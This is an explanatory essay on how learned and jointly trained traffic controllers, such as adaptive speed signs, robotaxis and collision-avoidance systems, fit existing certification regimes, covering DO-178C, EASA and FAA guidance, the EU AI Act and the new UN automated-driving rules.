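# Certifying Learned Controllers That Coordinate Shared Roads and Airspace

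## Learned controllers, shared infrastructure and certification

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in a conventional controller. Learned controllers have begun to coordinate traffic on shared roads and in shared airspace by setting the limits on electronic speed signs, driving robotaxis and advising pilots how to avoid collisions. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to establish that it is acceptably safe, a process generally called certification. Certification procedures were developed for products whose designers could explain every part, and they mostly examine one product at a time. They are poorly suited to a learned traffic controller because nobody wrote its rules and its effect depends on what the vehicles and signs around it do.

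### Policies and reinforcement learning

A speed sign over a motorway might have a controller that receives two measurements from roadside radar every 30 seconds: the speed of the traffic and its occupancy, the share of time for which vehicles cover the sensor's patch of road. The controller then posts a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. Its policy is the function that turns the measurements into a limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to a distribution over actions, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. When traffic is dense and slowing, a sensible policy puts most of the probability on the lower limits.

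Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The designer does not tell the controller which limit is right in which traffic. Instead the designer defines a reward, a number that the simulator computes after each action, and a training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with good consequences become more probable. The sign might earn a high reward for smooth flow and a low one for showing 70 above a stationary queue. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time,

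$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and a step lasts 30 seconds, a reward five minutes away counts for about a third of an immediate one. That is enough for the sign to learn to slow drivers early, at a small cost now, when doing so prevents a worse queue later. Whatever the designer leaves out of the reward has no influence on the result.

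### Joint training

Drivers approaching a queue pass several speed-limit signs, and a sudden drop from 70 to 30 between two of them would be a hazard. Designers therefore train the signs' controllers together. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers in a shared environment, rewarding each for its own result or for a common one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, used it for signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the system on which the example here is modelled. Each controller receives measurements from its own sensor and from the next sign upstream, as well as the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen.

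The mathematics shows what this does. With one controller, the return J depends on one policy. With n controllers, the return of controller i is

$$J^{i}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n),$$

where θ_1 to θ_n are the parameters of all the policies. Change the parameters of one sign and the best parameters for its neighbours may change as well. On Interstate 24 every sign has the same parameters, so training fitted the policy to a road full of copies of itself.

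*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) groups training methods by whether training and execution are centralized. In some methods, one program both trains and runs all the controllers, which requires fast and reliable communication while they operate. In others, each controller learns and acts separately. The most common methods train centrally and execute separately, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) finds the same pattern in its survey of transport research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how these methods work. During training, a function called a critic uses the state of the whole system and the actions of every controller to estimate how good a situation is. The training program uses those estimates to improve each policy, but the policy takes only local observations as input. After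 training, the developer discards the critic and installs the policies.

A deployed sign's output therefore depends on only a few local numbers, and an examiner could test the sign alone on a bench. But its parameters were trained with a critic that had access to the whole road. If the downstream sign dropped to 50 only for minor slowdowns during training, and went straight to 40 for serious ones, the upstream sign could learn to stay at 60 whenever it receives a 50 from downstream. If the downstream sign is later replaced with another make that posts 50 for serious queues too, the upstream sign will respond too weakly, although nothing in it has changed.

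Researchers call such habits conventions. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes them as "arbitrary conventions that only work among agents trained together". According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), policies may fail to cooperate even when they came from the same algorithm and differed only in the random numbers at the start of training, so the problem can arise between controllers from a single manufacturer. The paper's explanation is that a new partner leads the group into situations the policies were not optimised for. Research on zero-shot coordination studies how to train controllers that work with unfamiliar partners, and its standard test, cross-play, pairs policies from separate training runs. Much of this work uses cooperative games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), for instance, discusses the card game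 Hanabi, where players depend on conventions far more heavily than speed signs do. The games show that this dependence can arise, but its size in traffic should be measured for each system.

### Four ways to arrange traffic

Controllers that coordinate traffic, learned or not, are located in different places, and a controller's location determines who can change it and who has to accept the results.

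On Interstate 24 the controller is part of the infrastructure. A public traffic management centre supervises the signs, and drivers may ignore them. In a company fleet such as Waymo's robotaxis, one firm controls the software in every vehicle and can update them all quickly, but the surrounding vehicles belong to other people. A third-party service directs traffic without operating any vehicles. ANRA Technologies, for example, supplies drone operators with software that compares flight plans before take-off to find conflicts (strategic deconfliction). Vehicles can also coordinate directly. Two aircraft with ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision avoidance systems, exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends.

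These arrangements overlap in practice. A robotaxi on a motorway is subject to the road agency's speed signs, and a drone with an agreed flight plan may still carry its own equipment for avoiding other aircraft.

### Certification and its variants

Certification, broadly, is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. Legal systems differ in who makes the statement and what it covers.

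Under type approval, a public authority examines a design before sale, and its approval covers every unit the manufacturer builds to that design. Most of the world's large car markets outside North America use type approval, many of them under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation under that agreement for approving vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged.

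Under self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle complies with the safety standards. *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that federal law gives manufacturers this responsibility and that the agency approves nothing in advance. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, through a testing programme it has run since 1968.

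Operator approval concerns an organisation and how it operates. An airline needs its own certificate, which depends on its crews, maintenance and procedures, even if every aircraft it flies already has a type certificate. California likewise requires a robotaxi company to hold permits before it carries paying passengers.

Each of these statements holds only within limits. For automated vehicles, the limits are called the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which a system should work. An approval for motorways in daylight does not extend to city streets at night. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term more narrowly in its guidance on machine learning, where "operational design domain" applies only to the part of the system that contains the trained model and "operational domain" applies to the whole system.

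The evidence for complex systems increasingly takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the speed sign might claim that it will not show 70 to drivers approaching a stationary queue. The argument would break this into smaller claims (the radar detects the queue, the policy responds to the measurement, the display shows the policy's output), each needing its own tests or analysis. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. The new UN rules on automated driving centre on the safety case, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters chose to rely more on the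 safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Such tests suit a brake, whose stopping distance can be measured in a laboratory, but no list of them comes close to covering what happens in traffic.

### From requirement to code

Training a controller disrupts the usual way of approving software, most clearly in aviation, which has the strictest approval tradition. Airliner software normally follows the DO-178C standard, which requires traceability in both directions between requirements and code. Suppose the hand-written software for a speed sign has the requirement "when occupancy exceeds 30 per cent, post no more than 40". An engineer writes a line of code to implement it, and a tester checks the sign's output on either side of 30 per cent. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the line and the test, or trace the line back to the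 requirement that justifies it. Someone must justify or delete any line that has no requirement.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that investigators have attributed no commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under the DO-178 standard. This good record covers only code that fails to meet its requirements, not mistakes in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software largely did what its specification called for.

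A small neural network could replace the hand-written rule. With five inputs, two layers of 64 units and five outputs, one for each speed limit, it would contain 4,869 adjustable numbers. Training would set them all at once, and no requirement would correspond to any one of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the consequence. Engineers ordinarily derive requirements for the aircraft, then for each system, then for each item within it, and justify each level by the one above. With a trained model, the lowest level of requirements is the network itself. Engineers can trace the program that carries out the network's arithmetic back to the network's definition, but they cannot connect that definition to the purpose of the system.

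A frozen neural network, whose parameters do not change once it is approved and in use, usually gives the same answer to the same input unless its designer has it choose at random. The FAA classes such models as fixed and deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) therefore goes too far, for many controllers, in claiming that neural networks do not satisfy DO-178C's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. A tester can repeat a test as often as necessary, but can conclude less from a pass than with hand-written code. In the sign's code, one line governs every occupancy above 30 per cent, so a few well-placed tests cover the whole range. In the network, correct answers at 31 and 35 per cent do not guarantee a correct answer at 33.

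The underlying law may well work for learned controllers without major change. US rules require that an aircraft system perform its intended function and that its failures have acceptable consequences, and the FAA expects those rules to be adequate for trained models too. It considers the existing software guidance inadequate because that guidance depends on tracing requirements through to code. EASA proposes "learning assurance" instead, which relies mainly on evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance on data not used in training. Its guidance concentrates on models that learn from collections of data and leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition. EASA's 2025 rulemaking proposal has the same scope, as Unmanned Airspace reported. Even within that scope, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026)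 finds that EASA gives developers little guidance on how to trace a system's operating conditions through to the neural network inside it.

### Learned, jointly trained and still learning

Discussions of these systems often conflate three properties that raise different problems for an examiner. "Learned" refers to where the behaviour came from. Of the three, this property breaks traceability. "Jointly trained" means that policies were fitted to one another, so evidence about one vehicle or sign may not hold when it operates alongside others it was not trained with. A controller that is "still learning in service" changes its own parameters as it operates, so the version on the road may no longer be the one someone examined.

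The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A developer of learned AI may collect data in service, retrain the model and issue an update, but each version goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI keeps changing while in use, so nobody can examine every version, and the assurance has to cover the learning process instead. The FAA regards how to do this as a research topic.

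| System | Learned | Jointly trained | Still learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 speed signs | Yes | Yes, in simulation | No |
| Waymo robotaxis | In large part | Not publicly known | No, the company issues new releases |
| ANRA's drone traffic service | Not at its core, where a written rule compares flight plans | No | No |
| ACAS X | Yes, by the FAA's description | No, aircraft coordinate by messages | No |

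ACAS X is a borderline case of learning. Its designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft encounters unfold and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation. This involves less trial and error than training the speed signs did, but the result is still a large table of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. Waymo's cars run common software, but that does not mean they were trained together as a fleet. A company can train one policy to drive among human drivers and copy it into a thousand cars that do not rely on meeting one another, though they would all share the original policy's flaws.

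## What an approval covers: vehicle, operator, service or road system

Every approval covers something specific, such as a car design, a company or a drone traffic service. The examiner looks mainly at what the approval covers, so its scope largely determines whether anyone studies how several controllers behave together. The scope differs across the four arrangements, and ground-based air traffic control has its own European regime.

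| Arrangement | What receives the approval | Who grants it | Does anyone examine joint behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signals and speed signs | US: the installation on the road. EU: the AI system, if it is high-risk | US: the state or local road authority. EU: the supplier assesses its own system | Only if the road authority chooses to |
| Air traffic control equipment (EU) | The equipment, and each change to the provider's working system | EASA, the maker or the provider, depending on the equipment; a national authority may review the change | Yes, around one provider's system |
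| Company fleet | The vehicle design and usually the company's service | EU: national authorities. US: the maker certifies the vehicle and some states license the service | Not between companies |
| Third-party drone traffic service | The service provider | EU: a national authority or EASA. US: the FAA | In part, where providers exchange flight plans |
| Direct coordination between aircraft | Equipment built to a common standard | Aviation authorities | Yes, among aircraft that follow the standard |

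### Robotaxis

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a national authority approves a type of automated driving system. Approval under the new UN rules on automated driving, Regulation 185, is also by vehicle type. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. This definition reads most naturally as comparing one vehicle with another, and it does not mention fleet size.

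The manufacturer's file must describe the car and any servers or roadside equipment the system needs, and the assessment scenarios include lost connections and miscommunication. However, the 2022 text has no common data format for platoons of vehicles from different manufacturers. The Commission left it out because work on the standard was unfinished.

The regulation also lets member states set their own rules for the circulation of automated vehicles and the safety of local transport services. German law, for example, requires a state authority to approve the area in which a driverless service runs. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, states decide what a company needs before it can offer rides. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for deployment and the Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers, with each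 permit covering one company.

### Roadside controllers in the United States

No federal agency approves the algorithm behind a traffic light or an electronic speed sign. The Federal Highway Administration publishes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for signs, signals and road markings, and each state adopts it or a manual that substantially conforms to it. The manual covers what road users see, including a signal's colours, the order in which they appear and where the signal stands. It also constrains some timing, such as how long the yellow light lasts.

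The manual barely regulates the controller. Its 2009 edition allowed signs that change the speed limit with traffic and weather, provided that they display the appropriate limit at the proper times. It left the road authority to decide which limit was appropriate and prescribed no test for an algorithm that makes the choice. An agency that wants to try a new kind of display must ask the Federal Highway Administration for permission to experiment, but it generally has no reason to ask if a learned controller shows ordinary greens and reds.

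The decision therefore rests with whoever owns the road, usually a state transport department or a city. Many states test signal equipment before they let cities buy it. Florida's transport department, for example, keeps a list of approved products. These tests check that the cabinet and its software meet a specification, which may not cover how a trained policy behaves at 40 neighbouring junctions. Signal cabinets also contain a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects conflicting greens. The monitor protects against the most dangerous single output, but it won't detect a green that is legal but badly timed.

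An intelligent transport systems project that uses the federal highway fund also needs a systems engineering analysis, in which the agency sets out requirements, compares alternatives and identifies test procedures. A careful agency could use this analysis to examine a jointly trained signal network, but the rule does not require it to test the network's control policy against other companies' controllers.

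### The EU AI Act and road traffic

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does cover the algorithm. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

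The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system, but does not classify a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes as high-risk. A learned controller that directly sets speed limits looks much closer to the traffic-light software.

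The legal definition is harder to apply than the examples suggest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, revised the definition in July, two months after the draft guidelines. A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The condition about failure matters for adaptive signals, which suppliers tend to market as a way to reduce delay. In its chapter on products, the European Commission gives the example of software meant only to help a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently, which is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

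For infrastructure, however, the Commission's draft focuses on whether the software directly protects people or property, and it excludes systems that merely optimise. The Commission also asks providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and a supplier might cite the monitor that guards against conflicting green signals. *Recital 55* of the Act complicates this test because it describes these safety components as ones the infrastructure can function without. The Commission includes the signal controller, although a signalised junction can hardly function without it, and excludes the analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without it.

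The final guidelines may settle this. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised them by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still refers to a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Whether road traffic software is high-risk also depends on who uses it. In the Commission's reading, the user must be a road authority or traffic operator that its government has designated as critical under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same signal software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. The supplier may not know whether its software is high-risk in a given city, because a designated body does not have to disclose its status.

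The provider of a high-risk AI system for road traffic checks its own system and documents, without a notified body, the independent organisation that assesses many other products, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider also decides whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

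The Act still imposes substantial duties on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Article 15 also requires resilience to errors from interaction with people or other systems. If one supplier sells 40 jointly trained signals as a single AI system, the assessment of that system should therefore cover how the signals work together. The Act does not prescribe a test of those signals with a robotaxi fleet or with a competitor's signals across the city boundary.

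### Vehicles, aircraft and the new dates

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle and aviation rules. The European Commission's *Article 109* page gives the provision for vehicle safety. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* gives the one for aviation, along with the recital explaining that existing authorities and procedures stay in charge. Article 108 put the duty into six articles of the EU's main aviation regulation, including those on air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added it to seven more, including articles on air operations and aerodromes. EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness, described on its consultation page, responds to this duty.

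A learned controller for traffic lights may have to meet the Act's requirements without an independent examination, while one that drives a car is independently examined under vehicle law. Annex III has no entry for air traffic.

The Omnibus also postponed the main dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport. Requirements for Annex III systems, including those for road traffic, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For safety components of products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. ERTICO gives vehicle components as an example, but a robotaxi maker's obligations will still come from vehicle law. Article 108 and the other provisions that direct the Commission to adapt vehicle and aviation rules have applied since the Omnibus entered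 into force.

A signal controller already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for a public authority, as most are, its supplier and user must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Air traffic control equipment

In 2023, Europe introduced a system of conformity assessment for air traffic control that sorts ground equipment by function. EASA itself certifies equipment that controllers use to communicate with pilots, separate aircraft or prevent collisions. For radars, navigation aids and similar equipment, an EASA-approved design organisation declares that the design complies. For most other equipment, such as tools for managing traffic flow, the air navigation provider can issue a statement of compliance. A learned tool that controllers use to keep aircraft apart would therefore need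 an EASA certificate, while one that spreads departures over the morning might need only the provider's statement.

Before an air traffic service provider puts the equipment to work, or makes any other change to its functional system (its people, procedures and equipment), it must also assess the safety of the change. The assessment covers the parts that change and how they interact with the rest of the system and with their operating environment. The provider notifies its authority, which decides whether to review the change. Road traffic has no general equivalent, so a city that installs learned signals has no such duty to assess how they interact with everything already on the street.

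None of these rules was written with trained models in mind. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking on AI, lists 17 sets of rules the agency intends to amend, including those for ground equipment, air traffic services and U-space, Europe's drone traffic services.

### One city, many approvals

In a hypothetical city, companies A and B each run robotaxis, a learned controller adjusts the traffic lights, and delivery drones fly along a fixed corridor. The approvals would look roughly like this in California and in the EU.

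| Part of the traffic | In California | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles of A and B | Each manufacturer certifies its own | A national authority approves each type of automated driving system |
| Ride services of A and B | Two state permits for each company | Permission under national law for each company |
| Signal network | The city accepts it under the state's traffic manual | The road authority accepts it; from December 2027 the supplier assesses it if it is high-risk |
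| Drones and their operator | The FAA authorises the aircraft and flights | The national aviation authority authorises riskier operations; the drone may need separate design approval |
| Drone traffic service | The FAA, under the Part 146 framework it drew up for such services | A national authority or EASA certifies the provider |
| Airspace of the corridor | The FAA controls its use | The member state designates U-space airspace after a risk assessment |
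| A's cars among B's cars | No approval | No approval |
| Both fleets with the learned signals | No approval | No approval |
| One failure that stops cars, signals and drones together | No approval | No approval |

The missing approvals matter because the systems can affect one another without any of them breaking a rule. Suppose the signal controller gives more green time to whichever street has the longer queue at a junction, and was trained in a simulator where drivers keep to their usual routes. Both robotaxi companies send their cars along whichever street moves faster. When the main street gets more green time, both fleets shift to it, its queue grows, and the controller gives it even more. Buses and ambulances on the side street wait longer each time, even though the cars obey every signal and the controller works as its designers intended.

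An engineer could look for this loop by simulating the signals with both fleets' routing software. The city has no general right to that software, and neither company needs the other's to get its permits. If a problem appeared on the street, the agencies in California could then set conditions for each company, and the city could retune its signals.

Europe has a partial remedy for the problem in the last row of the table. Operators designated as critical must assess their dependence on services from other sectors, so a designated road authority should consider what happens when the mobile network fails. Robotaxi and drone companies take part in this resilience planning only if they are also designated or choose to help.

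### Does any regime approve a joint policy?

Some approvals examine how units coordinate, and the clearest example is collision avoidance between aircraft. Before authorities accepted ACAS X, its developers simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried the system. This was possible because every manufacturer has to build to the same standard. Robotaxi companies have no common control policy, and each can change its own.

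European air traffic control also comes close. If a provider introduced several learned tools that had been trained together, its safety assessment would have to include their interactions, and the authority could review that assessment. A network of signals from one supplier is a weaker case under the AI Act, because the supplier assesses itself. In all three cases, somebody has authority over the whole group of controllers, either through a standard or by owning or supplying the system. The gap arises when controllers from different organisations, which nobody selected as a group, adapt to one another on the same road.

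The HUCAN project tried to prepare certification for more complicated combinations. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it started from air traffic management built on many AI algorithms working as a "system of systems". In the project's first part, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues (2024) examined the obstacles to certifying such automation. ATC Network's *HUCAN proposes new approach to certifying AI in air traffic management*, a report from the project's final event in Florence, says the project then proposed a unified certification method for systems in the air and on the ground. The project also produced design guidelines for manufacturers. But SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that ran the research programme, classes HUCAN as exploratory research. The project had a budget of just under €1 million and no power to approve anything, and it ended in February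 2026. Its method will count as a counterexample only if EASA or a national authority adopts it.

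## Safety cases for automated road vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for two texts on self-driving vehicles, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. Neither sets a pass mark for the safety case, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. The same working group drafted both, and their technical content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties and bind countries differently.

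### Legal status

GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. The vote established the regulation at UN level, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country brings it into domestic law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should then start the national process of adopting some or all of the text. A member that cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. China has based national rules on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs.

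Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval. The United Nations notified members of it on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation counts as adopted at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the members object. It would enter into force on the same day, except in countries that objected or chose to start later. As of December 2026, therefore, no authority can approve a vehicle under it.

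A guidance document for both texts is still in draft. It presents the regulatory text alongside explanations and examples (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026) and creates no new obligations.

### What the manufacturer must show

A company that wants approval for a robotaxi first needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures through which it controls safety from development until the last vehicle is taken out of service. If a supplier changes the software in a sensor, for example, the system should ensure that someone checks whether the car now takes longer to detect pedestrians. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would also examine matters such as the company's safety policy and training plans. A company can pass these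 checks and still build a vehicle that drives badly, because they assess the organisation rather than the vehicle.

The safety case covers the driving itself. The company describes the ADS and its operational design domain, explains how the design limits risk, and makes claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. One claim might be that the robotaxi will not hit a pedestrian who walks out from between parked vans if a careful driver could have stopped in time. The argument might rest on how soon the sensors detect the pedestrian and how hard the car brakes. The evidence could include detection results at dusk and in rain, simulated runs with different walking speeds, and track tests with a dummy.

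The safety case has to cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. A June amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the company to describe how the ADS responds to a failure, for instance by relying on backup equipment or switching off some functions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the draft requires manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are enough. That description is fair, but any fixed number would encourage companies to address no more than that.

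Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because nobody can stage a million encounters on a test track. The company must show that its simulation is credible. The same June amendment requires the company to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the linked programs that model the sensors, the vehicle and surrounding traffic). A basic check is to run the same braking manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. The January draft went much further, requiring the qualifications of individual staff who work on the toolchain, which the Alliance considered excessive.

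A simulator's credibility matters more for a learned controller than for a hand-written one. If a company trains a controller in a simulator where wet roads have too much grip, the controller may learn to brake late in the rain. Tests in the same simulator will then show that braking late works. Only evidence from outside the simulator can expose the mistake, which is one reason for also requiring track and road tests. Engineers can safely repeat a dangerous encounter on a track, and public roads produce situations that nobody thought to script. The draft left each country to decide whether its authorities would run their own confirmatory tests.

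After deployment, the company must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder (UN News, 2026). The Alliance thought the injury threshold, which depended on medical attention, was so broad that it could include someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports was more concerned about missing context and asked that any US reporting rule modelled on the draft include the miles driven with the ADS engaged, since ten crashes in one million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million.

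Crashes are rare, so authorities would like earlier warnings. The European Commission presented one possible source to the UN working group in October 2026, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Researchers tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Such indicators could reveal that a fleet had begun to follow other vehicles too closely, but they would be of little use when a car stops safely in an obstructive place, such as in front of a fire station.

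### Standards behind the safety case

The UN texts largely leave engineering methods to the manufacturer, and industry standards supply them. ISO 26262, the long-established standard for car electronics, deals with faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such errors and test to find hazardous situations they do not yet know about.

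ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this work to components that contain trained models. It covers how a team specifies and checks its training data and argues that the model's remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics that the case must either address or justify omitting, requires independent assessment, and calls for measurements during service that would show if a claim was wrong. None of these standards sets an acceptable crash rate.

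The Alliance complained that the UN requirements for safety management overlap with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so companies would have to demonstrate much the same thing twice. It wanted authorities to accept compliance with the ISO standards where they cover the same subjects as the UN requirements.

### The competent and careful human driver

The January draft requires an ADS to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It does not specify a reaction time or crash rate for such a driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer explains how it has interpreted the benchmark, taking account of national differences. The guidance does not rank any method above the others. A manufacturer might compare its ADS with a model of a driver, or check whether the ADS does what careful drivers do, such as slowing beside parked vans. A manufacturer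 that uses data on real drivers must select and interpret them appropriately.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that choice. A driver travelling at speed v who reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a model driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, this driver avoids the collision, so a robotaxi that hits the pedestrian fails the comparison. If the model driver instead takes 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance rises to about 35 metres and the driver hits the pedestrian at roughly 29 km/h. A robotaxi that hits the pedestrian at that speed then passes, because the company assumed a slower driver.

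Consumer Reports and the Alliance both object that the benchmark lacks objective criteria, but they want different remedies. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA, if it ever adopts the benchmark, to define how it will measure equivalence, so that manufacturers can certify compliance and the agency can check. The Alliance would drop the comparison until research produces usable measurements, and rely on the absence of unreasonable risk in the meantime. But unreasonable risk is no easier to measure. In the United States, as Consumer Reports points out, regulators mostly decide which risks are unreasonable when they investigate defects, after the vehicles are already on the road.

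The draft also contains a non-comparative rule that the driving behaviour of the ADS must not cause collisions. The Alliance called this unachievable because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. The rule covers only collisions that the ADS causes, which answers part of the objection, but investigators often disagree about what caused a crash.

All of these comparisons involve one driver in one situation. They work well for judging whether a robotaxi brakes in time, but less well for judging a thousand robotaxis with the same policy. Those robotaxis could all make the same mistake in the same minute, which a thousand careful people would seldom do.

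### Blocking traffic and stopping

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic, because a vehicle can avoid every collision and still obstruct the street. A strict reading could rule out much normal driving, since a car joining a motorway often makes others adjust their speed. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed clarifying that the rule allows normal interaction, including merging from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other road users have to adapt (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

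Each of these examples involves a single vehicle. Suppose ten robotaxis from one company choose the same right turn in London, where a right turn crosses oncoming traffic. They fill the turning lane and block the lane beside it, although none waits longer than a careful human driver would. An authority could argue that the ADS, as the product installed in all ten, has disrupted traffic unreasonably. The company could answer that the examples of permitted behaviour include waiting to turn.

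Stopping raises a similar difficulty, because the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. An ADS must bring the vehicle to this condition when it cannot continue. The older term was minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should stop fully and apply its parking brake, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

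This freedom makes sense for a single breakdown, since a car with a failing steering motor should not keep driving to find a parking space. But it also affects reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records two omissions that SAE International, an engineering body that publishes many vehicle standards, pointed out in an April paper. Companies must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one, but that heading does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. When many robotaxis stop at once, as they have in San Francisco and Wuhan, each could therefore count as having behaved correctly. In September the UK asked the working group to consider what a vehicle's obligations are after it has stopped.

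### Duties that involve several vehicles

An ADS must respond to priority vehicles such as ambulances, obey traffic rules and detect whatever is relevant to its driving. Under the January draft, it must stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. These duties cover how one vehicle behaves around people and other vehicles. None of them requires it to exchange messages with another automated vehicle, negotiate a merge, or leave room for the rest of its own fleet. The testing provisions to which the Alliance objected also do not require a test with many copies of the same ADS, or with a competitor's.

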